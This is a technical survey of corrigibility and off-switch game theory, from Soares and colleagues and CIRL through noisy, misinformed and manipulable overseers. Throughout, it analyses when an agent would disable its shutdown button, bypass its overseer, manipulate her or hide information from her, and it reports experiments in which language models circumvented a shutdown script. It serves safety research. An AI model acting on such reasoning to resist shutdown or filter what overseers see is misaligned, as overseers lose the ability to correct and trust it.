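# Modeling a changing human overseer in corrigibility and off-switch frameworks

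## The off-switch game and the fixed human it assumes

In AI safety research, corrigibility is an artificial agent's disposition to accept or assist correction and shutdown without deceiving or manipulating its overseers. It matters because people who build a capable system will probably get its goal at least slightly wrong. The usual remedy for a faulty program is to stop it and change it, which fails if the system can prevent anyone from stopping it. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Since about 2015, researchers have formally studied when a machine that could prevent its own shutdown would choose to allow it.

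Corrigibility and off-switch models usually have two parties, an agent (often called the robot and written R) and an overseer (written H), the human who can correct the agent or switch it off. Researchers have analyzed the agent in great detail but have studied the human less, and the models mostly treat her wishes, judgement and knowledge as constants.

### What corrigibility asks for

Robert Miles suggested the word in 2014, and Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave it the informal definition that later work still starts from. A corrigible agent meets at least four criteria:

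1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, so that anything it builds must be corrigible too.

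The ban on manipulation is easy to overlook because the word "shutdown" brings a physical button to mind. An agent could leave the button working but persuade its programmers never to want to press it, which would meet the first criterion but not the second. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, include the ban in a one-line definition, under which the agent follows a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". The word "inappropriately" implies that some influence is appropriate, and people disagree about how much.

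They disagree even in the simple case of a button. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a narrower formulation by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad keeps the rule against preventing shutdown requests but drops the rule against causing them, because an agent whose own actions are heading for a catastrophe would do well to encourage people to switch it off.

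### Why a fixed goal works against the switch

According to the standard argument, an agent would resist shutdown even without a survival instinct. If an agent maximizes the expected value of a utility function U, a numerical score for outcomes, then for almost any U it can achieve a higher score while running than while off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning covers changes to the goal. Suppose the agent discovers that its programmers meant to give it a different function, U\*. The discovery gives it no reason to adopt U\*, because U assigns a poor score to a future in which the agent pursues something else. Soares and colleagues point out that the agent instead gains a reason to keep the programmers from noticing the difference.

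Suppose an agent values continued running at 10 and shutdown at 0, and the programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.3. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected value is 7. If it can disable the button by giving up 1 unit of value, its expected value is 9, so it disables the button to gain 2.

Rewarding the agent for shutting down can remove its incentive to disable the button, but too large a reward gives it an incentive to get the button pressed. With a reward of 20, leaving the button alone yields 13 on average, while getting somebody to press it yields 20, and the agent can reliably prompt programmers to press it by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues proved in a general three-step model that if the agent can make a press less likely by giving up some utility, a low enough shutdown reward makes that worthwhile. If it can make a press more likely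 in the same way, a high enough reward makes that worthwhile too. With the numbers above, any reward between about 6.7 and 10 removes both incentives. That range narrows as the agent loses less utility by disabling the button, and if it loses none, only a reward of exactly 10 works. Utility indifference extends this approach by keeping the pressed and unpressed branches exactly balanced, but it has faults of its own.

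Soares and colleagues also objected to adding penalties for deception, because the agent would still gain from changing the programmers' minds in ways the penalty's definition misses. They compared this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They preferred to build an agent that has no incentive to deceive.

Thorstad thinks the basic argument establishes less than its users suppose. Even if self-preservation serves one of an agent's goals, it may not serve everything the agent cares about, taken together. An agent that also gives weight to human preferences may have stronger reasons to stop than to continue. Ruling this out requires assumptions about the contents and weights of the agent's goals that the argument does not supply.

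The experimental evidence is suggestive but hard to interpret. In a 2026 experiment that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, still answered further problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting once the prompt explained that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. Much of the effect seems to reflect uncertainty over which instruction took priority, and the task had no real stakes. The experiment does still show that a model with an unfinished task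 will sometimes circumvent its own shutdown without anyone having trained it to.

Thorstad's other objection leads to the off-switch game. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions about preference and choice, an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without the press. An agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. Thorstad replies that this describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A dog with something foul in its mouth would rather eat it, but still drops it when told to. For an artificial agent, a request to stop is also information. People seldom ask for a shutdown without a reason, so the request should raise the agent's estimate that continuing would end badly. This gives an agent a reason to comply if it works for the human and knows it may have misjudged what she wants.

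### Assistance games

Turning that thought into a theorem requires a model in which the agent pursues the human's goal without knowing what it is. The starting point is the Markov decision process. At each step, an agent observes the state of the world, chooses an action and receives a reward. The world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Solving the process means finding a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less.

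Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added a second player and hid the reward function from one of the two. The name, CIRL for short, refers to inverse reinforcement learning, the technique of watching someone behave and inferring what reward they are pursuing. Researchers now call the wider family of such models assistance games: human and agent share one payoff, the human's, and only the human knows what it is. Formally a CIRL game is a tuple

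M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

with these parts:

- S is the set of world states.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) gives the probability of the next state s′, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters θ, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward that both players receive when the parameter is θ.
- P₀ is the probability distribution from which chance draws the starting state and θ together.
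- γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a value of θ. Both players know the distribution θ is drawn from, but only the human sees its value. At each step, both observe the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. Because they share the reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, even though neither behavior is written into the objective. The robot does not adopt the human's desires as its own. If it sees her get coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for her rather than imitate her by trying to drink it.

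In the game's definition, Θ is "a set of possible static reward parameters, only observed by H". The word "static" matters more than it may seem to. The transition rule T moves the world from state to state, but nothing in the game changes θ, including the players' actions and the passage of time.

An example from the same paper shows why the assumption matters. The human wants office supplies, and θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on paperclips, with 1 − θ going to staples. She first makes two items herself while the robot watches. Then the robot, alone, makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the robot starts with every value of θ equally likely and knows that she makes two staples whenever θ is below one third. After seeing her make two staples, it considers all values between 0 and one third equally likely, so it should act as if θ were the average, one sixth.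 Ninety staples are then worth 75, against 50 for the mixed batch. The inference is sound because the same θ determines both her choice and the value of the robot's output. If her θ had changed to five sixths in the meantime, those 90 staples would be worth 15.

### Three moves and a theorem

The off-switch game is about the smallest assistance game that can pose the question of shutdown. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave the robot one candidate action, a, whose value to the human is Uₐ. The human knows Uₐ. The robot has only a probability distribution over it, and moves first, with three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, perhaps by disabling the switch. It can tell her that it would like to do a and wait for her verdict. Or it can switch itself off, an outcome the authors score as 0. If the robot waits, the human either presses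 the switch or lets it go ahead. Both players receive these payoffs:

| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | Uₐ |
| Act | Uₐ | Uₐ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The off-switch game lets the robot decide whether the human has an off switch. Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that the aim was to measure the robot's incentive to escape oversight, which is possible only if the model includes escape as an option.

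Write π(Uₐ) for the probability that the human lets the action proceed when its value is Uₐ. This function is her policy, the whole of her behaviour in the game. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is what it expects from waiting minus what it expects from the better of its other two moves:

Δ = E[π(Uₐ) · Uₐ] − max{E[Uₐ], 0}

E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The robot waits when Δ is positive, and when Δ is negative it either acts or shuts itself down, whichever it expects to be better.

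A perfect overseer lets the action proceed exactly when Uₐ is zero or more. Theorem 1 shows that with such an overseer, Δ is never negative, so the robot never does worse in expectation by waiting. It also shows that if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, Δ is strictly positive and waiting is the only optimal move.

The proof is a pair of comparisons. Waiting and acting come to the same thing when the action is good, since the human allows it. When the action is bad, waiting yields 0 where acting would have yielded a loss. The advantage of waiting over acting is therefore the expected harm that she vetoes. Against switching off, waiting does equally well when the action is bad and better when it is good, so its advantage there is the expected benefit that she lets through. Δ is the smaller of these two quantities:

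Δ = min{ E[−Uₐ | Uₐ < 0] · Pr(Uₐ < 0), E[Uₐ | Uₐ > 0] · Pr(Uₐ > 0) }

Neither can be negative, and both are positive if both signs are possible.

Informally, the human's verdict is free information about whether the action is good. *The Off-Switch Game* compares its result to a classic theorem on the value of information, whose best-known proof is I. J. Good's from 1967. As Neth (2025) restates it in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, an agent that maximizes expected utility, and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability, never expects to do worse by learning free information before it chooses. The match is close but not exact, because an agent that defers must follow the verdict as well as learn it. With a perfect overseer this makes no difference, because a robot that knew the sign of Uₐ would choose as she does. If her verdicts can mislead, a robot that only learns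 them may choose differently from one that defers.

### A worked example

Suppose the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. If the robot acts at once, its expected payoff is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it waits for a perfect overseer, she allows the action only when it is worth +1, so the expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Waiting therefore beats acting at once, the next best option, by Δ = 0.2.

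The formula gives the same answer. The harm she vetoes is 0.2, the benefit she lets through is 0.8, and Δ is the smaller of the two. More generally, if the action is good with probability p, then Δ is the smaller of p and 1 − p. It peaks at p = 0.5, when the robot is most uncertain whether the action is good, and shrinks as the robot grows more confident either way. At p = 0.99 the robot still prefers to wait, but only by 0.01 points.

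The advantage of asking also shrinks when utility can take more than two values. Neth works through a case of Russell's in which a digital assistant, Rob, considers booking an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob thinks her utility from the booking could be anything from −40 to 60, with all values equally likely. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is 90 percent sure she would like the hotel, and asking is worth 40.5 against 40 for booking outright. The theorem still holds, but the advantage of asking has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

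Anything that reduces the margin can therefore reverse the decision. The payoff table includes no penalty for asking, but if the time spent consulting the human lowered the payoff by 0.25, waiting in the +1/−1 example would be worth 0.55 and the robot would act. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the game's main results depend on feedback carrying no such penalty. The human also has to be the only source of information, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise themselves. If the robot could disable the switch, find out the action's value some other way, and then decide, it would again expect 0.8, the same as from deferring, so it would no longer strictly prefer to leave the switch alone.

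The result depends on the link between the human's verdict and the value of the action. If the human were replaced by lightning that cut the power half the time, whatever the action was worth, waiting would be worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, and the robot would do better to fit a lightning rod. A robot that modelled its overseer as a similarly random hazard would also try to prevent her from switching it off.

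The robot's incentive to wait depends just as much on its uncertainty. A robot that is sure the action is worth +1 gets 1 by acting and 1 by waiting for a perfect overseer, so it has no reason to wait. If there is any chance that she vetoes by mistake, it will bypass her. *The Off-Switch Game* warns designers that an agent too confident in its estimates will be hard to correct. It also warns that a robot made more uncertain than the evidence warrants defers more and accomplishes less, and that this loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose among.

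The theorem has held up mathematically. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the robot's uncertainty as an opening move by Nature, which draws the value of the action from a distribution that both players know. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the human send a signal from which the robot estimates her utilities, and proves again that with a fully rational human the robot never disables the switch. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses over many steps between acting alone and asking. The original game reappears as the one-step case, but the AI in this version defers because of a reward structure it has learned and does not need to be uncertain about what the human values.

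The theorem may not answer the original worry. Soares and colleagues had considered uncertainty about the utility function as a route to corrigibility and rejected it. They imagined an agent told to maximize people's internal satisfaction but unsure what produces it. The programmers expect that, if it misbehaves, they can tell it they are dissatisfied. The agent learns but remains incorrigible. It investigates whether opiates or stimulants give people more satisfaction, and it resists every attempt to stop the drugging by switching it off.

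This is consistent with Theorem 1. The off-switch game defines the human's policy as a function of Uₐ, the quantity the robot maximizes, so a press of the switch is evidence about that quantity. In the drug example, the programmers' objection gives the agent no evidence about which drug works better, so the agent has no reason to heed it. The theorem thus assumes an agent that already interprets the human's decision correctly, and getting a real system to do so is a large part of the difficulty. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that agents with settled goals have reason to resist human override, calls the corrigibility programme the strongest reply to its own case. It adds that deference depends on how well calibrated the agent is and on where else it can get its information.

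### Three constants

The robot can obey the human, ignore her or switch itself off, but it has no way to change her, whether by flattering, misleading, tiring, training or persuading her. The game therefore addresses the first of the four criteria, tolerance of shutdown, but cannot represent a violation of the second, the ban on manipulation. Three facts about her stay fixed throughout the game.

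One thing the model holds fixed is what the human wants. Chance draws θ, or Uₐ in the off-switch game, before play begins, and asking her reveals it without changing it. Neth notes in passing that this may fail even in the hotel case, since Rob's proposal might change Alice's preferences, and Good's theorem assumes that learning doesn't change utilities. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes existing alignment approaches generally as making the same assumption, and shows that it can lead them to implicitly reward a system for influencing its users in ways they may not want. The definition also requires that she can observe θ, and it is hard to find a reading on which θ is both stable and visible enough. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that if θ is something like a person's welfare in the philosopher's sense, it might reasonably be constant, but it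 is doubtful that she can observe it at the outset. If θ is closer to how she feels from day to day, she can observe it well enough, but the claim that it never changes "is just wrong".

Another is how well she judges, which the model represents with the policy π. Theorem 1 assumes that she judges perfectly. The same paper also considers a human who makes mistakes, with more serious mistakes being rarer, but her error rate is still a setting of the model that the robot's actions can't change. The model can't represent an overseer who has approved the last five hundred proposals without reading them.

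The last assumption concerns what the human knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, point out that the original game assumes she knows everything the AI knows. She sees the true value of the action, and the AI describes its plan accurately and completely. This is a strange assumption because the research was prompted by cases in which the AI knows more than the human.

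Each of these can change on its own, as people's tastes, skills and information do, or because of the agent's actions. The following sections vary each in turn, beginning with an overseer who makes mistakes.

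## Deferring to an overseer who errs or knows less

The guarantee that an agent never does worse by waiting holds only for an overseer who judges perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. It would be irresponsible, they write, for the car to show the child an off switch. The car already knows that it should drive safely to school, and a toddler could hardly recognize a fault in the driving or respond to it sensibly. Most overseers judge better than a toddler but not perfectly, and how well they must judge for waiting to be worthwhile depends on how uncertain the agent is.

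### Noise in the verdict

To study this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a noisily rational human, who makes costly mistakes much less often than cheap ones. She lets the action proceed with probability

π(Uₐ; β) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Uₐ/β))

where β is her noise level. As β approaches 0 she stops making mistakes, and as it grows without limit her verdict approaches a coin toss. At β = 1 she wrongly vetoes an action worth 1 about 27 percent of the time, but an action worth 5 less than 1 percent of the time.

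Suppose the agent's belief about Uₐ follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Theorem 2 of the off-switch paper then gives its incentive to wait:

Δ = σ² · E[dπ/dUₐ] − |μ| · Pr(C)

- μ is the agent's best estimate of the action's value. Without an overseer, the agent would act if μ were positive and switch itself off if μ were negative.
- C is a correction, meaning that she overrides this best guess. If μ is positive, a correction is a press of the switch. If μ is negative, it is letting the action go ahead.
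- |μ| · Pr(C) is what the agent would expect to lose if corrections came at random, like lightning.
- dπ/dUₐ is how much likelier she is to allow the action when it becomes slightly better. Its average over the agent's beliefs measures how closely her verdict tracks the action's value.
- σ² is the agent's uncertainty. It multiplies the average slope because a verdict that tracks the value helps only an agent that doesn't already know the value.

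The proof uses the fact that E[X·f(X)] = μ·E[f(X)] + σ²·E[f′(X)] for a smooth function f of a normal variable X with mean μ and variance σ². Substituting π for f shows that waiting is worth μ·E[π] + σ²·E[dπ/dUₐ]. If μ is positive, the alternative is to act, which is worth μ. The advantage of waiting over acting is therefore σ²·E[dπ/dUₐ] − μ·(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that she presses the switch. The negative case works the same way.

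For an overseer with β = 1 and an action with μ = 1, the agent's decision depends on σ. If σ is 1, her tracking of the value is worth 0.178 to the agent and the correction term is 0.303, so Δ is −0.125 and the agent acts without asking. If σ is 2, the same overseer's tracking is worth 0.562 and the correction term is 0.352, so Δ is 0.21 and the agent waits. In the toddler's car, σ is small and β is large, so Δ is negative and the car keeps driving.

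For a noisily rational human, the average slope equals E[π(1 − π)]/β. It shrinks if her verdicts are very noisy or very predictable. For example, the agent learns little from a switch press if the overseer nearly always presses the switch.

### How accurate she has to be

The condition is easier to see in the +1/−1 example, where the action is good with probability 0.8. Let the overseer judge correctly with probability c, whichever kind of action it is. She allows a good action with probability c and a bad one with probability 1 − c, so waiting is worth

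0.8c − 0.2(1 − c) = c − 0.2

Acting at once is worth 0.6, so Δ = c − 0.8, where c is the overseer's accuracy. The agent defers if c is 0.9, because waiting is then worth 0.7, but bypasses her if c is 0.7, because waiting is then worth 0.5. More generally, if the agent thinks the action is good with probability p above one half, then Δ = c − p, and the agent defers only if her accuracy is at least as high as its confidence.

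Bayes' rule gives the same threshold. If the agent's confidence that an action is good is 0.8 and an overseer with accuracy 0.7 vetoes it, the probability that the action was good is 0.24/0.38, or 63 percent. The agent would expect her veto to be a mistake, so it has no reason to ask her. This can happen even if her judgement doesn't get worse, for example if her accuracy stays at 0.9 while the agent's confidence rises from 0.8 to 0.95.

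This rule assumes that good and bad actions matter equally and that she is equally reliable about both. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* drops both assumptions, along with the bell curve and the particular form of noise in Theorem 2. It represents an erring human as a perfectly rational player with a random utility function. With some probability Nature gives her the true utilities, and otherwise it gives her their exact opposites, so that a mistaken verdict is the correct verdict of someone with reversed tastes. The agent's best move then depends on five numbers: the probability p⁺ that the action is good, its average values e⁺ when good and e⁻ when bad, and the probabilities r⁺ and r⁻ that she judges a good and a bad action correctly. With p⁻ = 1 − p⁺, waiting is worth

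p⁺r⁺e⁺ + p⁻(1 − r⁻)e⁻

(The theorem as printed has r⁻ where it should have 1 − r⁻, but the last line of its proof is right.) So waiting beats acting when the harm she correctly vetoes, p⁻r⁻|e⁻|, exceeds the benefit she wrongly vetoes, p⁺(1 − r⁺)e⁺. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* objects that the robot in this version never learns the human's preferences, so it isn't really playing an assistance game. The objection is fair, but the comparison between waiting and acting doesn't depend on whether the robot learns them.

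An overseer who approves everything unread has r⁺ = 1 and r⁻ = 0. Both sides of the comparison are then zero, so the agent is indifferent between asking her and not asking. Even if the agent requests permission every time, that doesn't show that the permission does any good.

Unequal stakes can greatly raise the accuracy required of the overseer. Neth returns to the hotel case in which Rob is 90 percent sure that Alice would like the booking, and supposes that her answer misrepresents her preference with probability ε. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, against 40 for booking outright, so Rob stops asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent. Rob is only 90 percent confident itself but needs Alice to be almost 99 percent reliable, because a mistaken refusal loses a booking worth 45 on average, whereas a mistaken approval loses only 5.

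Errors at that rate are easy to imagine. Rob may mishear Alice, or she may be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. Neth points out that an agent built to ignore these possibilities would do badly at many real tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, because its picture of people would be too naive. Rob still values information, but that does not lead him to defer. At ε = 0.02, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while hearing Alice's answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book regardless of her answer.

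Neth grants that Rob is behaving sensibly if his prior beliefs are reasonable, since an agent should not follow an answer that is probably wrong. But the off-switch game appealed to people because it seemed to avoid the need to specify the right reward function, and specifying the right prior over rewards is presumably just as hard. An agent with a strange prior could be confident in a plan to halt climate change that permanently turned the sky orange, and carry it out without asking. In the hotel case, Rob's decision not to ask does Alice very little harm if his estimates are right, but if they are wrong, only her refusal would have corrected them.

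Neth also argues that some agents may not defer even to an overseer who never errs, because they have reason to refuse free information. An agent may avoid evidence that could mislead it if it gives special weight to worst cases or uses ranges of probability instead of exact figures. Good's theorem also requires an agent to be certain about its own updating, which is hard to achieve. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a sophisticated agent would know that its updating can fail. If there is any nonzero chance of failure, there is some situation in which the agent should decline to learn. This weakens the proof more than the practical case for uncertainty, because such an agent might still defer nearly always. Neth answers that a single refusal could be irreversible, and that anyone who expects refusals to be very rare needs to argue for that.

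### Obedience declines as the agent learns

An agent can learn little from a single verdict. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a long series of orders. At each step the human tells it which action to take, and it decides whether to comply. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, and only the human knows the weights θ. The robot estimates θ from all her orders so far and picks the action that is best under its estimate. Its obedience is the probability that this is the action she ordered.

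"Should Robots be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) proves that the optimal robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she isn't, a robot that combines evidence from many orders can infer what she wants more accurately than some of those orders express it. As its estimate of her preferences converges on their true value, θ, its rate of obedience converges on the probability that her order is the best one available. If she gives the best order 70 percent of the time, the robot will eventually obey about 70 percent of the time. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, the robot's obedience fell over time while its advantage over a blindly obedient robot grew. This advantage eventually became larger with noisier humans, but took longer to reach because their orders carried less information.

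This decline underlies an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call "fully updated deference". An uncertain agent defers because it expects to learn from the overseer, so its incentive to defer lasts only while it has more to learn from her. The incentive can disappear even if the agent is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent with no way of learning more about its reward function behaves exactly as if it had a single known reward, the average of the ones it considers possible. Once the agent has learned all it can from her, it will pursue that average and treat an attempt to stop it as an obstacle. It is then one of the agents with settled goals that *The Veto Variable* predicts will resist override.

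Some defenders of assistance games reply that this is harmless if the agent has learned correctly. An agent that knows what the overseer wants and ignores only her slips is serving her well, and few people would want an assistant that checked with them before every small movement. Milli and colleagues take a similar view of the long term. The reply is sound, but it depends on the agent's model of her being right, and Milli and colleagues also show how much can go wrong if it isn't.

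In their simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the features she cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than a robot that just followed orders. A robot whose model included irrelevant features was more obedient than necessary but eventually reached the maximum advantage. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also recommend a cruder estimate of θ, the value that makes her past orders most probable, ignoring prior beliefs. A robot that uses this estimate follows her first order whenever that order would be best under some θ. If the robot is wrong about her noise level, its estimate of θ is scaled up or down, but it chooses the same action.

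That predictable obedience to a first order can also be used to test the robot's model. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and calculates how often it would have obeyed if each order had been the only one it had seen. If that rate is well below 100%, its model probably lacks something, so it keeps obeying after the trial. With a ten-order trial, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when no features were missing.

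A static θ also lets the agent finish learning. If the overseer's preferences kept changing, her old orders would go out of date and the agent would still have reason to consult her.

### When the agent's model is wrong

Richer models and trial periods guard against particular errors. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) instead considers an ordinary programming mistake. An agent chooses between a safe option worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and tells the agent what to do. In 90 percent of cases the agent has the correct formula. In the other 10 percent, a sign error gives it 2 + 52θ, which makes the risky option look better than the safe one for either value of θ.

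With the faulty formula, her instructions can't help, because they inform the agent about θ and no value of θ would change its choice. In the 5 percent of cases where the formula is wrong and θ is 1, she loses 50, which subtracts 2.5 from the expected value of the game. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the game has a negative expected value however well she plays.

Carey then tries several repairs:

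- Adding a shutdown option changes nothing, because the faulty agent sees no reason to use it when told to.
- Hard-coding the agent to obey a shutdown order works. She orders the safe option, and gives the shutdown order if the agent heads for the risky one. This is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.
- If the agent can take a route on which she has no chance to give the order, the hard-coding fails and the expected value is negative again.
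- Rewards for shutting down fail much as they did for Soares and colleagues. A large one makes the agent shut down even when its formula is correct, and one that exactly compensates it fails if the detour around the button gains it anything.

None of this contradicts the theorems, which assume that the agent's beliefs about θ and how θ determines reward are correct. A sign error violates that assumption. But people mostly want an off switch for cases in which their other assumptions have failed. If the switch works only when the prior and the reward function are free of serious mistakes, it is least dependable in those cases.

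Carey also shows that the trial period can miss an error. An agent's software might confuse a good action with a bad one, so that the agent performs the bad one whenever it intends either. If the human repeatedly chooses the good action during the trial, the agent predicts her choices perfectly and passes its own test. When the trial ends, it performs the bad action indefinitely. Carey instead favours a small shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify, can override the rest of the system, and gives the agent no incentive to remove it. Carey thought such a design feasible within an assistance game but did not supply one.

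### An overseer who lacks information

An overseer may also reason flawlessly from too few facts. Garber and colleagues explored this with a game about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has obtained some code for the job, which is either legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs, with 0 for not running it:

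| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for her verdict, she must decide without knowing what the code is. On version 1.0, running the code loses 1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, running it gains 2 on average, so she agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The pair does better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code run on both systems contributes (3 − 1)/4, and modern code that the human allows only on version 2.0 contributes 5/4, for a total of 7/4. This is the best they can do without communicating, and it means the agent bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time. The agent risks a loss of 1 that she could have blocked, because asking her would also let her refuse a gain of 3.

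The agent's private information causes this. Garber and colleagues proved that if the agent's observations add nothing to the overseer's, it can always defer without loss, even if she is ignorant of much else. If her observations add nothing to the agent's, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the overseer more information or the agent less does not always increase deference.

A variant of the game has three versions of the operating system and two types of code:

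| Her system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the overseer can see only whether the version number begins with 1 or 2. She refuses on a 1 and agrees on a 2. The agent then does best to wait with both types of code, for an expected payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, she does best to refuse on 1.0, where type B code would be disastrous, and agree on 1.1 and 2.0. The agent cannot tell her which type of code it has, so she applies this rule to both. It is ideal for type B code but blocks type A code on 1.0, where it works, and allows it on 1.1, where it fails. Her new information therefore makes her verdict more useful for type B code but less useful for type A code, which the agent now does better to run without waiting for her. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, and the agent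 waits half as often.

Taking information away from the agent can have the same effect. In another example, a bug-fixing assistant can see whether a program has few, some or many bugs, and its attempts are more likely to do harm if the programmer is an expert. With full information, the assistant asks when there are few or some bugs and acts only when there are many. If it can no longer distinguish some from many, it acts in both cases, because asking would forgo too many useful repairs.

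Unlimited communication solves the problem. An agent that can tell the overseer everything it has observed can always defer to her afterwards, and in the file-deletion game this would raise the payoff from 7/4 to 2. Limited communication is less dependable. Garber and colleagues built a family of games in which an agent with no way to signal always waits, an agent with two possible messages almost never waits, and an agent with three always waits.

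Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the overseer can be a concern even though the agent does so only when it raises the payoff it shares with her, because the payoff in a model may omit part of what she cares about, including, perhaps, keeping control. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. The examples do show that how often an agent asks its overseer is a poor measure of how well informed she is.

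### Changing what the overseer sees

In all these games, the agent does not decide what the overseer knows. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) let the agent affect what she knows in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They define interference as taking an action that gives the overseer less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. The agent in their models shares her goals completely, but they found three reasons why it might still interfere.

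One reason for an agent to hide information from its overseer is to convey something to her. Suppose she asks her computer for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics chips, so she can install one. The agent can see which versions are compatible with her other software, but she can't. If it can't tell her directly, its best policy is to delete the incompatible versions from the list, so that she picks one that works.

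Whether this leaves her worse informed depends on what she knows about the agent. If she doesn't know its policy, the shortened list gives her less information than the full one, but if she knows that it removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can tell which ones are compatible. Emmons and colleagues proved that if one judges whole policies by what they tell a human who knows the agent's policy, the two players can always do as well as possible without interference. They avoid the word "deception" because such a human can still form accurate probabilities about the world, although she may be less certain than she would have been. Real users who don't know about the filter lack this protection.

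The incentive also disappears if the agent can tell the overseer what it knows. But explanations take time and people misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to persist even in systems that can send text messages. They also simulated a choice among products in which the agent could hide some options based on qualities only it could see, but doing so also hid qualities only the overseer could see. The more private information the agent had, the stronger its incentive to hide options.

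An agent may also interfere to learn the overseer's preferences. For example, she is choosing between two computers on a cluster, both built around ordinary processors, and the agent wants to know whether she would prefer one built around graphics chips. Her choice between the real machines won't reveal this, but it will if the agent makes one of them look like a graphics machine. The agent can then use the answer when it schedules her later jobs. The interference benefits her over many decisions, but it shows her a choice that doesn't exist. She could avoid it by agreeing with the agent that picking the first machine means "I prefer graphics chips", but hardly anyone would behave that way. Letting her state her preferences directly is more realistic.

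The remaining reason is noise in her own choices. Suppose she must choose between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The agent can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which setting is better. With the summary, she values the better setting at its average, 4. If she is noisily rational with a noise level of 1, she chooses correctly 98 percent of the time, for an expected payoff of 3.93. With the manual, she almost never errs when the better setting is worth 7, but she errs 27 percent of the time when it is worth 1. Her expected payoff is then 3.86, so the agent does better by withholding the manual. Emmons and colleagues proved that such a case exists for every positive, finite level of noise.

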